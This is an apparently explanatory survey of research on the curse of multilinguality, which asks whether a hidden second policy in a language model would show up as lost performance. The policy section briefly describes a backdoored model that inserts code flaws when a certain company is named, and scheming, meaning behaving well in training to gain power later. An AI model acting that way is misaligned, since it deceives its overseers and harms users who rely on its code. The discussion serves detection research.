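# The curse of multilinguality and what it suggests about the capacity cost of a second policy in one model

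## What is the curse of multilinguality, and why does it bear on hidden policies?

The curse of multilinguality is the drop in a language model's performance on each of its languages when developers train it on more languages without making it larger. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) coined the name in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, after training models on sets of 7 to 100 languages. Adding languages improved performance up to about 15, especially for languages with little training text. Beyond that, scores fell for every language. The usual explanation is that a network has limited capacity and every language uses some of it. Other things might have to share that capacity too, including behaviour the developers never intended.

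### What a language model learns

A tokenizer splits a language model's input into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words or single characters. In one common training task, the model predicts the next token. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In another common task, the developers blank out some of the tokens and the model fills them in from the words on both sides. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and Anikina, 2024) describes both tasks. GPT-3 was trained on the first, and Conneau and colleagues trained their models on the second.

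Training changes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. After each batch of text, the training program shifts them slightly in the direction that would have made the true tokens more probable. XLM-R, the largest model that Conneau and colleagues trained, has 550 million parameters. The procedure is the same for every language, so a Swahili sentence shifts largely the same parameters as an English one.

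Loss measures the error in a model's predictions. The loss on one token is the negative base-two logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits and one eighth gives 3 bits. These losses are averaged over text the model has not seen, and lower is better. Two models' losses are comparable only if the same tokenizer split the text. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) therefore used one fixed tokenizer for each language across more than 10,000 small models. Many other studies instead report test scores, such as accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

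### Many languages in one set of weights

Multilingual models are appealing partly because one system is easier to run than a hundred. The better reason to train one is that many languages don't have enough text for a model of their own. Conneau and colleagues report that a BERT-type model, a widely used design from 2018, usually needs at least a few hundred mebibytes of text, and many languages' Wikipedias are smaller than that. If a model can apply to Portuguese what it learned from Spanish, it needs less Portuguese text.

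Help of this kind is called positive transfer. Spanish and Portuguese share an alphabet, much of their vocabulary and most of their grammar, so a change in the weights that improves predictions in one tends to improve them in the other. English and Chinese share far less. Many of the changes learned from English text do nothing for Chinese, and some cause interference by undoing what the model has just learned from Chinese text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs, that Spanish helped Portuguese and English interfered with Chinese.

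To test a pair of languages, they train one model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens and record its loss. They then train a second model on an even mix of the target and a partner language, and count the tokens it needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion, it has trained on 42 billion tokens of the target, the same as the first model, so the partner made no difference and the score is zero. The score is +0.5 if the partner helps enough to reduce the total to 63 billion, and −0.5 if it does enough harm to raise the total to 105 billion.

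Capacity is how much a network can learn and store. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they usually count parameters. Capacity dilution is the decrease in each language's share of a fixed capacity as the number of languages grows. Divided evenly, XLM-R's 550 million parameters come to 5.5 million for each of its 100 languages, and would come to almost 79 million each if it had only seven.

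Developers don't actually divide the network among languages, though, and a parameter that encodes something common to Spanish and Portuguese serves both. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) makes this point mathematically for embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words and sentences. It proves that the length these lists need to preserve each language's structure and its alignment with the others grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. For 7,000 languages, about 30 extra dimensions can be enough. In some settings, the models trained for the paper still got worse as languages were added, so training may not achieve what the proof shows is possible.

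A parameter count also may not show which kind of capacity a model lacks. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) considers three candidates: the dimensions available for representing words, the attention mechanism through which a token draws on the tokens around it, and the vocabulary. Dilution and interference are also different, at least in principle, since two languages could interfere with each other even in a network with ample capacity. The literature often treats them as the same, as in a caption by Conneau and colleagues that reads "dilution (interference)".

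### How much text each language gets

A high-resource language has far more training text than a low-resource one. In mC4, a large collection of web text, English has about 9.7 trillion characters. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) puts this at more than 92,000 times the amount for Yoruba. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, English has 2.8 trillion tokens and Swahili has 770 million.

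Researchers have no agreed threshold between low-resource and high-resource languages. Chang and colleagues call a language low-resource at 1 million tokens and high-resource at 1 billion. Swahili, with 770 million tokens, would be near the top of that scale, yet Conneau and colleagues use it as one of their two standard examples of a low-resource language.

Somebody has to decide how often the training program picks each language. Under the natural distribution, each language's share of training matches its share of the available text. Under uniform sampling all languages get the same share. Temperature sampling lies in between. If language *l* has *n* tokens of text, its share is

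$$\text{share}_l = \frac{n_l^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{k} n_k^{1/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the languages and τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the natural distribution and an infinite one gives uniform sampling, as *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) sets out. Here is what the choice does to three invented languages:

| Units of text available | Natural (τ = 1) | Temperature τ = 2 | Uniform |
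|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.1% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 33.3% |

Projects differ widely in how much they flatten the distribution. Conneau and colleagues used an exponent of 0.3, or a temperature of 3.33. According to Chung and colleagues, mC4 has 70 times as much English as Chinese, and that temperature reduces the ratio in training to about 3.5. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), on models for Southeast Asian languages, uses a much gentler temperature of 1.21, which lowers English's share from 94.3% to 89.7%.

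Boosting small languages can make the model memorise their text instead of learning from it. With a temperature of 3.33 and a trillion training tokens, the model sees the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. The UniMax method of Chung and colleagues gives every language an equal share of training but caps the number of passes through any one language's text. Repetition matters when studying the curse because its effects on a language can look just like those of insufficient model capacity.

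The sampling scheme also determines how much training data the existing languages lose when others are added. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. English always took 40 billion, and the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. The first 25 shared the remaining 60 billion tokens. After 375 more languages were added, the original 25 still had 55 billion under the natural distribution, because the new languages have so little text. At a sampling temperature of 3.3, they had 22 billion. Reporting only that a model was trained on 400 languages would not distinguish these two runs.

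### Policies, and why languages are a guide to them

A policy is a mapping from situations to actions or outputs. For a chatbot, it maps the conversation so far to a reply. A second policy is another way of behaving, held in the same weights and used only in some situations. For example, a model might write sound code unless the request mentions a particular company, in which case it inserts a flaw. If the developers never test it with that company's name, the second policy stays hidden. In a more worrying case, called scheming, a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later, for goals that its developers did not intend.

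It is hard to measure how much performance a model would lose by carrying a hidden policy, but researchers have repeatedly measured how much a network loses by holding several languages. Those measurements bear on an argument in AI safety that a second policy would use up capacity and so show up as worse performance.

### Which comparison a figure comes from

Published figures on the curse can seem to conflict because researchers held different things constant. One of these is the amount of training data. Say a model learns four languages from 100 billion tokens, 25 billion for each, and the developers want eight. If they keep the total at 100 billion, each language drops to 12.5 billion, and the model may get worse at a language simply because it has trained on less of it. If they keep 25 billion for each language, the total doubles, and any loss comes from sharing the model with the added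 languages.

Foroutan and colleagues increased the share of English in the training data in two ways. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss on the other languages rose once English made up at least half the data. When they instead kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, that loss hardly changed, even with English at 60% of the mix.

Whether total data grows with the number of languages or stays fixed can also change the size of an effect without removing it. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a tiny model of 1.49 million parameters to turn spellings like "tmrw" into standard words, on up to twelve language datasets. The average score peaked at two languages, then fell by about 40% when each added language came with its own data, and by about 52% when the total stayed fixed. The 40% drop doesn't isolate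 the effect of crowding, because every run stopped after at most 8,000 training steps, so a model with twelve languages could spend less time on each.

Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, dealt with this problem in models that read text as images. They doubled the amount of text in each training step whenever they doubled the number of languages, so their models with 4, 8 and 16 languages all trained on each language's text about 4.3 times.

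The baseline also matters. Chang and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues both compare multilingual models with monolingual ones. The comparison by Conneau and colleagues that gave the curse its name starts at seven languages, so it doesn't show the effect of going from one language to seven.

In Rahbar's experiment, the measured loss for Turkish depends heavily on the baseline. Turkish scored 0.102 alone, 0.125 with five partner languages and 0.102 again with eleven. The twelve-language model therefore scored almost a fifth lower on Turkish than the six-language model, but no lower than the model trained on Turkish alone. The monolingual baseline is the better fit for hidden policies, because the question there is what a network loses by carrying anything besides its main task.

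The quantity held fixed can change within a single chart. The English-only model of Kesen and colleagues had the same total budget as their four-language model, so it was trained on four times as much English. From four languages to sixteen, the amount of English stays the same. The change from one language to four therefore reflects both less English and the added languages, while the change from four to sixteen reflects only the added languages.

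## How much does each language lose when others are added?

The first large measurements came from machine translation, a few months before the term "curse of multilinguality" was coined. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a single model at Google to translate between English and 102 other languages. It handled high-resource languages worse than separate models did, but low-resource languages better. Conneau and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models, as did Chang and colleagues. The loss varied a great deal with model size and with how the researchers measured it.

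### One translation model for 103 languages

The training data were 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, each with the same sentence in English and another language. The number of pairs per language ranged from about 35,000 to almost 2 billion. For comparison, the team trained a separate model for each of the 204 translation directions, counting Swahili to English and English to Swahili as two. Most of these models had about 375 million parameters. The shared model had only slightly more, about 400 million, for all 204 directions.

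The team scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores for the 25 languages with the most data, the 52 in the middle and the 25 with the least. Both shared models used a sampling temperature of 5.

| Direction and languages | Separate models | Shared model, 400 million parameters | Deep shared model, 1.3 billion parameters |
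|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, high-resource | 37.61 | 33.85 | 37.47 |
| Into English, middle | 31.41 | 30.25 | 34.63 |
| Into English, low-resource | 21.63 | 26.96 | 31.21 |
| From English, high-resource | 29.34 | 28.03 | 29.46 |
| From English, middle | 17.50 | 16.91 | 17.67 |
| From English, low-resource | 11.72 | 12.75 | 12.52 |

In the smaller shared model, high-resource languages lost 3.8 points on translation into English, a tenth of their score, while low-resource languages gained 5.3 points, a quarter of theirs. Translation from English changed less, with high-resource languages losing 1.3 points and low-resource languages gaining 1.0.

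The effect on each language depended heavily on how often it was sampled during training. High-resource languages lost 3.0 points when translating into English even under the natural distribution, which favours them. Low-resource languages also did worse in that run, losing 3.5 points into English and almost half their score from English. With nearly uniform sampling, low-resource languages gained 5.7 points into English, but the high-resource loss grew to 4.4. High-resource languages scored below the separate models in all three settings.

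To isolate the effect of the number of languages, Arivazhagan and colleagues also trained models on 10, 25 and 50 languages and compared scores on the ten languages that all the models shared. Scores fell for all ten as the number of languages grew, and they fell most for languages with large or moderate amounts of data. Direct translation between two languages other than English, such as Yiddish and German, mostly improved, although the models had never trained on such pairs. The 102-language model did better than the 10-language model on five of the six pairs in the team's results. The score for Yiddish to German rose from 9.0 to 20.0, while the score for French to Chinese fell from 15.1 to 11.8.

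Much of the loss came from training one network to translate in both directions. When the team trained a model of the same size only to translate into English, the high-resource languages recovered 2.8 of the 3.8 points they had lost. In a model that only translated from English, they recovered 0.7 of 1.3 points. The team's explanation is that all translation into English uses the same skill, writing English, while translation from English requires writing in 102 different languages, and the team saw little transfer among those tasks. On this view, a network handles many kinds of input better than many kinds of output.

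The team then built two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one with wider layers and one with more layers. The deep model nearly matched the separate models for high-resource languages into English and slightly beat them from English. It also raised the low-resource scores into English by another 4 points. The wide model did nearly as well as the deep one for high-resource languages into English, at 37.13, but its low-resource scores from English dropped to 11.14, below those of the separate models. The two models had about the same number of parameters, so parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's capacity.

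The separate models in this comparison still had about 375 million parameters each, so the deep model matched specialists less than a third of its size. A specialist with 1.3 billion parameters might have scored higher than either. Google kept enlarging the shared model, and *Exploring Massively Multilingual, Massive Neural Machine Translation* (Bapna and Firat, 2019) reports that a 128-layer version with over 6 billion parameters improved scores by an average of 5 points across all languages.

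Some of the high-resource loss may come from the shared model training less on each direction. Each of its training steps covered 4 million tokens spread over 204 directions, or about 20,000 per direction on average. A separate model trained on 1 million tokens per step, about 50 times as many.

The comparison also depends on the amount of data. Earlier in 2019, Aharoni, Johnson and Firat, in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, had trained on 102 languages with at most a million examples per direction and surpassed strong bilingual baselines. Their results probably differed because the cap left even French and German short of data, so the bilingual models for those languages were weaker and the languages had more to gain from the others.

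### The experiments that named the curse

Conneau and colleagues studied the question in language models that fill in blanks, rather than in translation models. They trained models on seven languages for which they had tests (English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu) and on larger sets of 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages that included those seven. All the models had the same network design, with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

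The main test was XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%. The models learned the task from English examples and were then tested in all seven languages. A score in Urdu therefore depends both on how well the model knows Urdu and on how well a skill learned in English carries over.

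Average accuracy was 71.8% for the model trained on seven languages and 67.7% for the one trained on 100, which made about one-seventh more errors. Performance improved up to 15 languages and declined after that. These models were trained on Wikipedia, and the same trend appeared in models trained on a much larger collection of web text.

A separate comparison covers the step from one language to seven. The team trained a single-language model for each of the seven and compared it with the seven-language model:

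| Training text and model | English | German | Chinese | Swahili | Urdu | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one language each | 84.5 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 60.1 | 57.3 | 73.4 |
| Wikipedia, seven together | 82.3 | 74.7 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| Web text, one language each | 86.7 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 77.5 |
| Web text, seven together | 85.7 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 71.2 | 66.9 | 76.2 |

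On Wikipedia text, sharing a network with six other languages lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, though German lost 5.3 points and Urdu gained 5.0. The English column is the cleanest because both English results come from models that learned the task from English examples. English lost 2.2 points with Wikipedia text and 1.0 with web text. A German-only model can't learn the task from English, so the German column mixes the effect of sharing a network with the difficulty of transferring a skill between languages.

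The average loss disappeared when the team taught the seven-language model the task using machine-translated examples in all the languages together. Its average rose to 76.3% with Wikipedia text and 80.0% with web text, both above the averages for the single-language models. English reached 84.6% with Wikipedia text, against 84.5% alone. Capacity dilution may still have affected the model, but the extra examples more than made up for it. This matters for the argument about hidden policies because someone looking only at the final scores would have seen no penalty.

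Conneau and colleagues next tested whether a larger network could recover the lost performance. They increased the hidden size, the number of values that represent each token inside the network, from 768 for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language model, while the 100-language model improved but still performed worse than it.

Their formula for counting parameters gives the three networks roughly 200, 280 and 360 million, assuming that the internal layers widened in proportion. On that estimate, about 40% more parameters were enough for a 30-language model to match the seven-language one, but about 80% more were too few for a 100-language model to do so. As in the translation work, the larger models were compared with a smaller one. A seven-language model with a hidden size of 960 might also have improved, so the result doesn't show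 that adding 23 languages did no harm.

The team attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which had stayed at 150,000 tokens. Split evenly, that is over 21,000 tokens per language for seven languages but only 1,500 for 100. When a language has fewer tokens, its words break into more and shorter pieces. In a related experiment on 100 languages, the team enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Some of the loss that seems to come from having too few parameters can therefore come from dividing them poorly between the vocabulary and the rest of the network.

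XLM-R, the team's final model, gives a rough idea of how small the loss can be for English in a network of several hundred million parameters. Trained on 100 languages, it averaged 91.8 on GLUE, a collection of English tests, while RoBERTa, a strong English-only model, averaged 92.8. XLM-R has 550 million parameters and RoBERTa has 355 million, but almost all the extra parameters come from XLM-R's larger vocabulary, and both models have 24 layers of the same width. They were trained on different text, so the one-point gap isn't a clean measurement of the curse.

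### Ten thousand small models

Test scores like these are hard to compare across languages, and many languages have no tests. Chang and colleagues measured loss instead, which requires only text the model wasn't trained on. They trained over 1,900 models on single languages and 8,454 on several, covering 252 languages. The single-language models had 4.6, 11.6 or 29.5 million parameters. The multilingual versions had 8.7, 19.8 or 45.8 million, because the added vocabulary required more parameters.

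Each multilingual model had one target language, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text. The team added another 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens, split equally among ten other languages. These were either the most or the least similar to the target, judged by grammar, geography and shared vocabulary. For English, the most similar included Dutch and Swedish, and the least similar included Japanese and Tamil.

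The amount of training on the target language stayed the same no matter how much text in other languages was added. A model with a billion tokens of English always trained on them twice, and adding a billion tokens of other languages made training 50% longer.

A change in loss is hard to interpret on its own, and the same change can mean different things in small and large models. The team therefore converted it into an amount of data. For each language they took a very small reference model and defined a score *y* as its loss minus the loss of the model under test, so a higher score is better. They then fitted a curve to the scores of the single-language models:

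$$y = c - a\,x^{-b}$$

Here *x* is the base-ten logarithm of the number of training tokens, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that the fit determines. Solving for *x* gives the amount of text a single-language model would need to reach any given score:

$$x = \left(\frac{a}{c-y}\right)^{1/b}, \qquad \text{equivalent tokens} = 10^{x}$$

As an invented example, suppose a French-only model scores 3.0 after training on a billion tokens, and the curve gives a score of 2.8 for 370 million tokens. If a model trained on a billion tokens of French and a billion of other languages scores 2.8 on French, adding the other languages lowered the score as much as removing 63% of the French text (630 million tokens).

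Adding other languages usually helped low-resource languages. The best case was a target language with 1 million tokens and 100 million added tokens from similar languages. In the largest models, this helped as much as adding 33% more text in the target language. Dissimilar languages gave a gain equivalent to 22% more text, and in the smallest models the gain was only 12%. Similarity in grammar mattered most, accounting for about 24% of the variation in scores among the largest models. Including geography and shared vocabulary raised that only to about 26%.

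Adding more text in other languages wasn't always better. Raising the amount from 100 million tokens to a billion cut the gain from similar languages in the largest models from 33% to 22%. Languages with 10 million tokens of their own did worse with a billion added tokens, except in the largest models.

Adding other languages hurt performance on high-resource languages at all three model sizes. Adding a billion tokens of other languages to a billion tokens of the target language was like removing 63% of the target-language text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. Because the loss was greater in the smallest models, Chang and colleagues infer that limited capacity is the likely cause.

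These percentages can make the change in loss seem larger than it is. Extra text helps less and less as a model gets more of it, so even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large share of the data. Removing 63% of a billion tokens leaves 370 million, which on the fitted curve raises loss less than half as much as a cut to 100 million would. The 88% figure is more serious because it leaves 120 million tokens, close to a tenfold cut.

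The conversion is also imprecise. The team checked it by hiding some of the single-language models and using a curve fitted to the others to estimate how much text the hidden ones were trained on. The estimates were typically off by a little more than a factor of two, which is large compared with a gain of 33% but small compared with the roughly eightfold reduction behind the 88% figure. The main results should be less affected, because they extrapolate less than this check did and average over many languages. However, for target languages with only one single-language model, the curve's shape comes from high-resource languages. The direction of the effects is more certain, because the team tested it on the scores directly, before converting them to tokens.

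Similar languages, which had helped low-resource target languages the most, hurt high-resource ones slightly more than dissimilar languages did. The difference appeared in all 12 comparisons and was statistically significant in 7. In the 2024 published version, Chang and colleagues suggest that similar languages have a stronger influence on the model's predictions in the target language, which helps when the model has learned little of that language but can make its predictions worse later, when it is learning finer details.

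For example, many Danish and Norwegian words are the same or nearly so, so a model with very little Danish text can learn a lot from Norwegian. A model that already knows Danish well has more to gain from learning small differences, such as the word for "of", which is "af" in Danish and "av" in Norwegian. Training on Norwegian text makes the model more likely to get these wrong. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, two tasks can be very similar and still interfere, which could matter when the second task is a hidden policy that differs from the first only in certain situations.

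### Small networks and many languages at once

The high-resource figures are more relevant to hidden policies because a model's main task gets plenty of training. All three teams found that high-resource languages lost performance and that larger networks reduced or offset the loss. Later work on small or older models, including Rahbar's experiment, is consistent with these findings. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, multilingual models were worse than monolingual ones at distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words in both English and Spanish.

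But these networks were small by the standards of 2026. The main experiments on the number of languages used models of at most a few hundred million parameters, and the largest translation models that Arivazhagan and colleagues tested had 1.3 billion. With larger models, Longpre and colleagues describe the curse as mild, and Foroutan and colleagues found English largely stable as they increased the number of languages from 25 to 400.

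The early experiments also never added just one language. Chang and colleagues always added ten, Conneau and colleagues went from one to seven, and the smallest shared translation model had ten languages besides English. A second policy would be a single addition, and dividing the total loss by the number of added languages would poorly estimate the loss from adding one, because the first few additions can improve performance.

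Of the three teams, only Chang and colleagues both compared their models with single-language ones and kept the amount of training in the target language constant. Theirs is therefore the best-controlled measurement of how much a language loses by sharing a network, but their models were by far the smallest. They argued that a network able to hold tens of high-resource languages without reaching its limits would probably be impractically large, citing evidence that English alone requires 70 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as their largest model had.

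## Is limited capacity the cause, or less and worse data?

Chang and colleagues inferred a shortage of capacity because their smallest models lost the most. Other researchers blame the training data. The dispute is hard to settle because adding languages usually changes several things at once, and most of them could lower a language's score even in a network with room to spare. Take a model that already learns Spanish:

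| Possible cause | What changes when other languages join | What should remove the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less text | Spanish gets a smaller part of a fixed training budget | Keep the amount of Spanish text the same |
| Fewer updates | Training ends after fewer passes through the Spanish text | Train for longer |
| Noisy text | The new languages bring badly cleaned web pages | Clean the added text |
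| Small vocabulary | Spanish words break into more pieces | Enlarge the vocabulary, or do without one |
| Too few parameters | The network can't store all it needs for every language | Enlarge the network |

To separate these causes, researchers could train one model on Spanish alone and another on Spanish plus other languages. Both would make the same number of passes through the same Spanish text, split into the same tokens. The text in the other languages would be as clean as the Spanish. If the multilingual model were still worse at Spanish, the difference would come from sharing the network. The researchers would then repeat the comparison with larger networks, training both models at each size. If the difference shrank as the networks grew, limited capacity would be the likely cause.

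Training the models for longer is another way to test the cause. If a shared model is behind only because it has had too few updates, it should catch up. If it has run out of capacity, it should stay behind, or fall further behind as the Spanish-only model keeps learning. Existing experiments cover different parts of this test.

### A tiny model and twelve languages

Rahbar makes an especially direct inference from falling scores to a crowded network. Rahbar trained the small spelling-correction model on every number of languages from one to twelve, with random selections of languages, for a total of 390 runs. Most words need no correction, so a model that copied its input would have high accuracy. Rahbar therefore used the error reduction rate:

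$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{copying accuracy}}{1 - \text{copying accuracy}}$$

If copying gets 90% of words right and the model gets 93% right, the rate is 0.3. Averaged over ten languages, the rate was 0.312 for models trained on one language, 0.316 for two and 0.191 for twelve. The rate for English fell by more than three quarters, from 0.384 when the model was trained on English alone to 0.088 when it was trained on eleven other languages as well.

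Scores fell even further when Rahbar fixed the total amount of training data. Rahbar takes this as evidence that the decline comes from sharing one small model and has nothing to do with the amount of data. But fixing the total leaves each language with less text, which would also make scores fall further.

The runs without a fixed total have a different problem, the limit of 8,000 training steps, which allows 58 passes through the English data but only 7 through the data for all twelve languages. Rahbar ended a run early if its scores stopped improving, so the limit may not have mattered. But if the twelve-language models were still improving at step 8,000, longer training would have recovered some of the loss.

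Some errors may also come from words that mean different things in different languages. In an English message "u" should become "you", but in Croatian "u" is an ordinary word meaning "in". The model processes one word at a time, and its vocabulary has no symbol that marks the word's language, so a model trained on both languages has to treat "u" the same way in each, however many parameters it has.

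Rahbar left Spanish and Italian out of the average because the model damaged more words in these languages than it repaired. Both did better when trained with eleven other languages than alone, with Spanish improving from −0.847 to −0.451. They also had the fewest training words that needed correcting, about 550 and 920, so a lack of examples probably hurt them more than sharing the model did. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of fewer parameters per language, less training per language and interference, and uses "capacity" to cover all three. The experiment therefore shows that this model handled twelve languages badly, but not whether it was too small.

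### Translation models in four sizes

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, did vary the size of the model. They trained translation models with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary, on up to 15 languages paired with English. They compared each shared model with a model of the same size trained on a single language pair:

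$$I = \frac{L_{\text{separate}} - L_{\text{shared}}}{L_{\text{separate}}}$$

Here *L* is the loss on unseen sentences. If the separate model has a loss of 2.0 and the shared model 2.1, *I* is −5%. A negative value means that sharing increased the loss.

In one case, English-to-Spanish translation had 15 million sentence pairs, a fifth of all the training data. Sharing severely harmed it in the two smaller models, did no harm at 176 million parameters, and clearly helped at 704 million. Spanish made up the same fraction of training at every size, so the size of the network also affected whether sharing did harm.

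The team's translation scores also show how much depends on sampling. Czech had the most data, with 52 million sentence pairs. It made up about 27% of the training examples under the natural distribution and about 11% at a temperature of 5. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English into Czech:

| Parameters | Czech only | 15 languages, natural distribution | 15 languages, temperature 5 |
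|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 19.6 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| 44 million | 22.1 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| 176 million | 23.1 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| 704 million | 22.9 | 23.4 | 21.9 |

Under the natural distribution, Czech lost 2.9 points in the smallest model and gained half a point in the largest. The higher temperature lowered its score by another 1.3 to 2.2 points at every size. In the largest model, the whole loss came from the choice of temperature. Uniform sampling, which Longpre and colleagues used to fit their scaling law, reduces the share of large languages even more.

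Arivazhagan and colleagues also used a temperature of 5, so sampling probably accounts for some of the loss they reported. Sampling can't account for all of it, because their high-resource languages did worse even under the natural distribution. The amount of text may explain the difference, since their largest language had nearly 40 times as many sentence pairs as Czech had here.

Shaham and colleagues found that the ratio of parameters to training text affects when sharing a model between languages does harm, so a model that is large enough for one amount of text can be too small for more. When they cut the Spanish data to a quarter and the other languages' data in proportion, the 44-million-parameter model behaved much as the 176-million-parameter model had with the full data, and sharing began to do harm at the same point in both.

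The harm to Spanish depended mainly on how much other material the model had to learn, and much less on the number of languages. The team trained Spanish alongside 15.2 million sentence pairs from one, four or fourteen other languages. With the full Spanish data, it made little difference how many languages the other pairs came from, or whether a single added language was French or Chinese. For the argument about hidden policies, this means that one complicated second policy might need as much capacity as several simple ones.

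These experiments don't completely separate capacity from training time. Every run had at most 100,000 steps, so adding other languages reduced the number of passes through the Spanish data. Larger networks often learn more from each example, so they may have coped better with fewer passes. Shaham and colleagues also left the effect of low-quality text to future research.

### A shared vocabulary and models without one

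Accuracy fell by 4.1 points when Conneau and colleagues went from seven languages to 100, and rose by 2.8 points when they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens at the same total model size. The gain looks large beside the loss, but one shouldn't be subtracted from the other, because the models that lost 4.1 points already had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

In another test, the team enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to 512,000 tokens and kept the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy rose by more than 3 points, but this result is harder to interpret because the new tokens added nearly 300 million parameters.

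Kesen and colleagues avoided the vocabulary problem because their models read text as images and have no vocabulary. They also equalised the text and the number of passes for each language, as the developers of X-MOD, a model with language-specific modules, did in one of their tests. When Kesen and colleagues increased the number of languages from four to sixteen in an 86-million-parameter network, scores for the original four dropped on all five tests. Less text, fewer passes and a crowded vocabulary can't explain that result. However, the larger runs also used bigger batches and a higher learning rate.

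A network with 307 million parameters, trained on the same sixteen languages, beat the smaller four-language network on all five tests. A shortage of capacity is the most likely explanation for the loss from adding languages. The extra parameters more than made up for that loss, but the team trained no four-language network of the larger size, so it is unclear whether adding languages still hurts performance at that size.

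### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues worked with much larger networks and found very little of the curse. The table gives the English results of their 3-billion-parameter models, which all trained on the same amount of English:

| Other languages | English loss, natural distribution | English loss, temperature 3.3 | English test score, natural distribution | English test score, temperature 3.3 |
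|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

Under the natural distribution, the loss on English text was the same with 400 other languages as with 25. With temperature sampling, it rose by 0.032, so the model typically gave the true token a probability 2 or 3% lower. The margins of error on the test scores are nearly 2 points, so differences between rows mean little.

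The gap of about 7 points between the two sets of test scores is puzzling, because with 25 languages the two models had almost the same loss on English. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that the natural distribution helps English by including more German and French, but that should also have lowered the English loss. The losses are therefore safer evidence here than the test scores.

The team suggests a different cause for each sampling method. The first is a "curse of capacity" under the natural distribution, meaning that a model can absorb only so much text, regardless of language. The second is a "curse of data quality" under temperature sampling, because boosting the smallest languages makes their noisy text a larger share of the training data.

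The stable English loss is less surprising given how little text the new languages contributed. Under the natural distribution, the 300 languages added after the first 100 had about 100 million tokens in total, a thousandth of the training data. Like Shaham and colleagues, the team varied the number of languages while keeping the amount of non-English text constant, and found that the number hardly mattered. The experiment had no English-only model trained on the same 40 billion tokens, so it can't show how much the first 25 languages hurt English performance.

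With temperature sampling, the last 200 languages had 7.6 billion tokens, compared with roughly 10 million under the natural distribution. Noise in that text may have caused the damage, but the team never compared clean and noisy text from the same languages. Repeating the small languages' text or losing helpful text in large languages could also have caused it. In a separate experiment with no English in the training data, loss on English fell as the largest languages got a greater share of the data.

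Under temperature sampling, performance worsened even on the 25 largest languages. As the number of languages rose from 25 to 400, losses on the earlier languages rose by up to about 0.1. To find out how much of this came from having less text, the team repeated the experiment without taking text away from existing languages. At each step they added text for the new languages, so the first 25 kept their 60 billion tokens when the total rose to 50 languages. Losses again stayed stable under the natural distribution, and they rose by less than before under temperature sampling.

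Much of the original increase therefore came from the reduction in text. The rest could come from limited capacity, interference or poor text. These controlled runs don't measure the total effect of going from 25 languages to 400, because each one matches only the run before it. By the last step, the first 25 languages had 25 billion tokens, down from 60 billion at the start.

The team also tried introducing English or a few large languages first and the others later. Losses on the early languages rose whenever the team added new ones, then recovered. The other languages ended with about the same loss whatever the order, so training order doesn't seem to cause the curse.

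The team's strongest evidence against limited capacity as the cause is that adding English to a fixed amount of other text hardly changed the loss on the other languages. The team added up to about 135 billion tokens of English, far more text than the hundreds of small languages had contributed, and the result was similar at 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. The benefit of training on English may have roughly offset the capacity it took up, but any net harm to the other languages was very small.

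### Cleaner text and longer training

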